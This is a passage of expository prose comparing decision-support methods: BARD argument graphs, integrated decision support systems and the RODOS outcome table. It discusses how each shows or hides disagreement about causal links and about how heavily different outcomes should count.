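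Defenders reply that a graph shows where people disagree. In BARD, members can compare their published graphs while the group is working and see that one has an arrow another lacks. They can then argue about that arrow instead of the conclusion. Without a graph, two officials might argue about the voucher scheme for an hour before discovering that they disagree only on whether shops would raise their prices.

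But the final product loses much of this. A BARD team produces one report, based on the highest-rated network or a facilitator's compromise. An integrating decision support system likewise includes only the graph its panels settled on, so readers of the Warwickshire graph cannot tell whether anyone objected to an arrow. A graph also shows which outcomes count but not how heavily, and people often disagree about the weights.

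The RODOS table handles weights better than a graph could. If two officials care only about cancers and cost but disagree about whether SL2_2 or SL2_10 is better, they must disagree about whether averting a fatal cancer is worth 7.3 million roubles. They may never agree, but each can see what the other is assuming. A food-security system could do the same by publishing each policy's effects on health, education and cost separately, along with the ranking under each party's weights.
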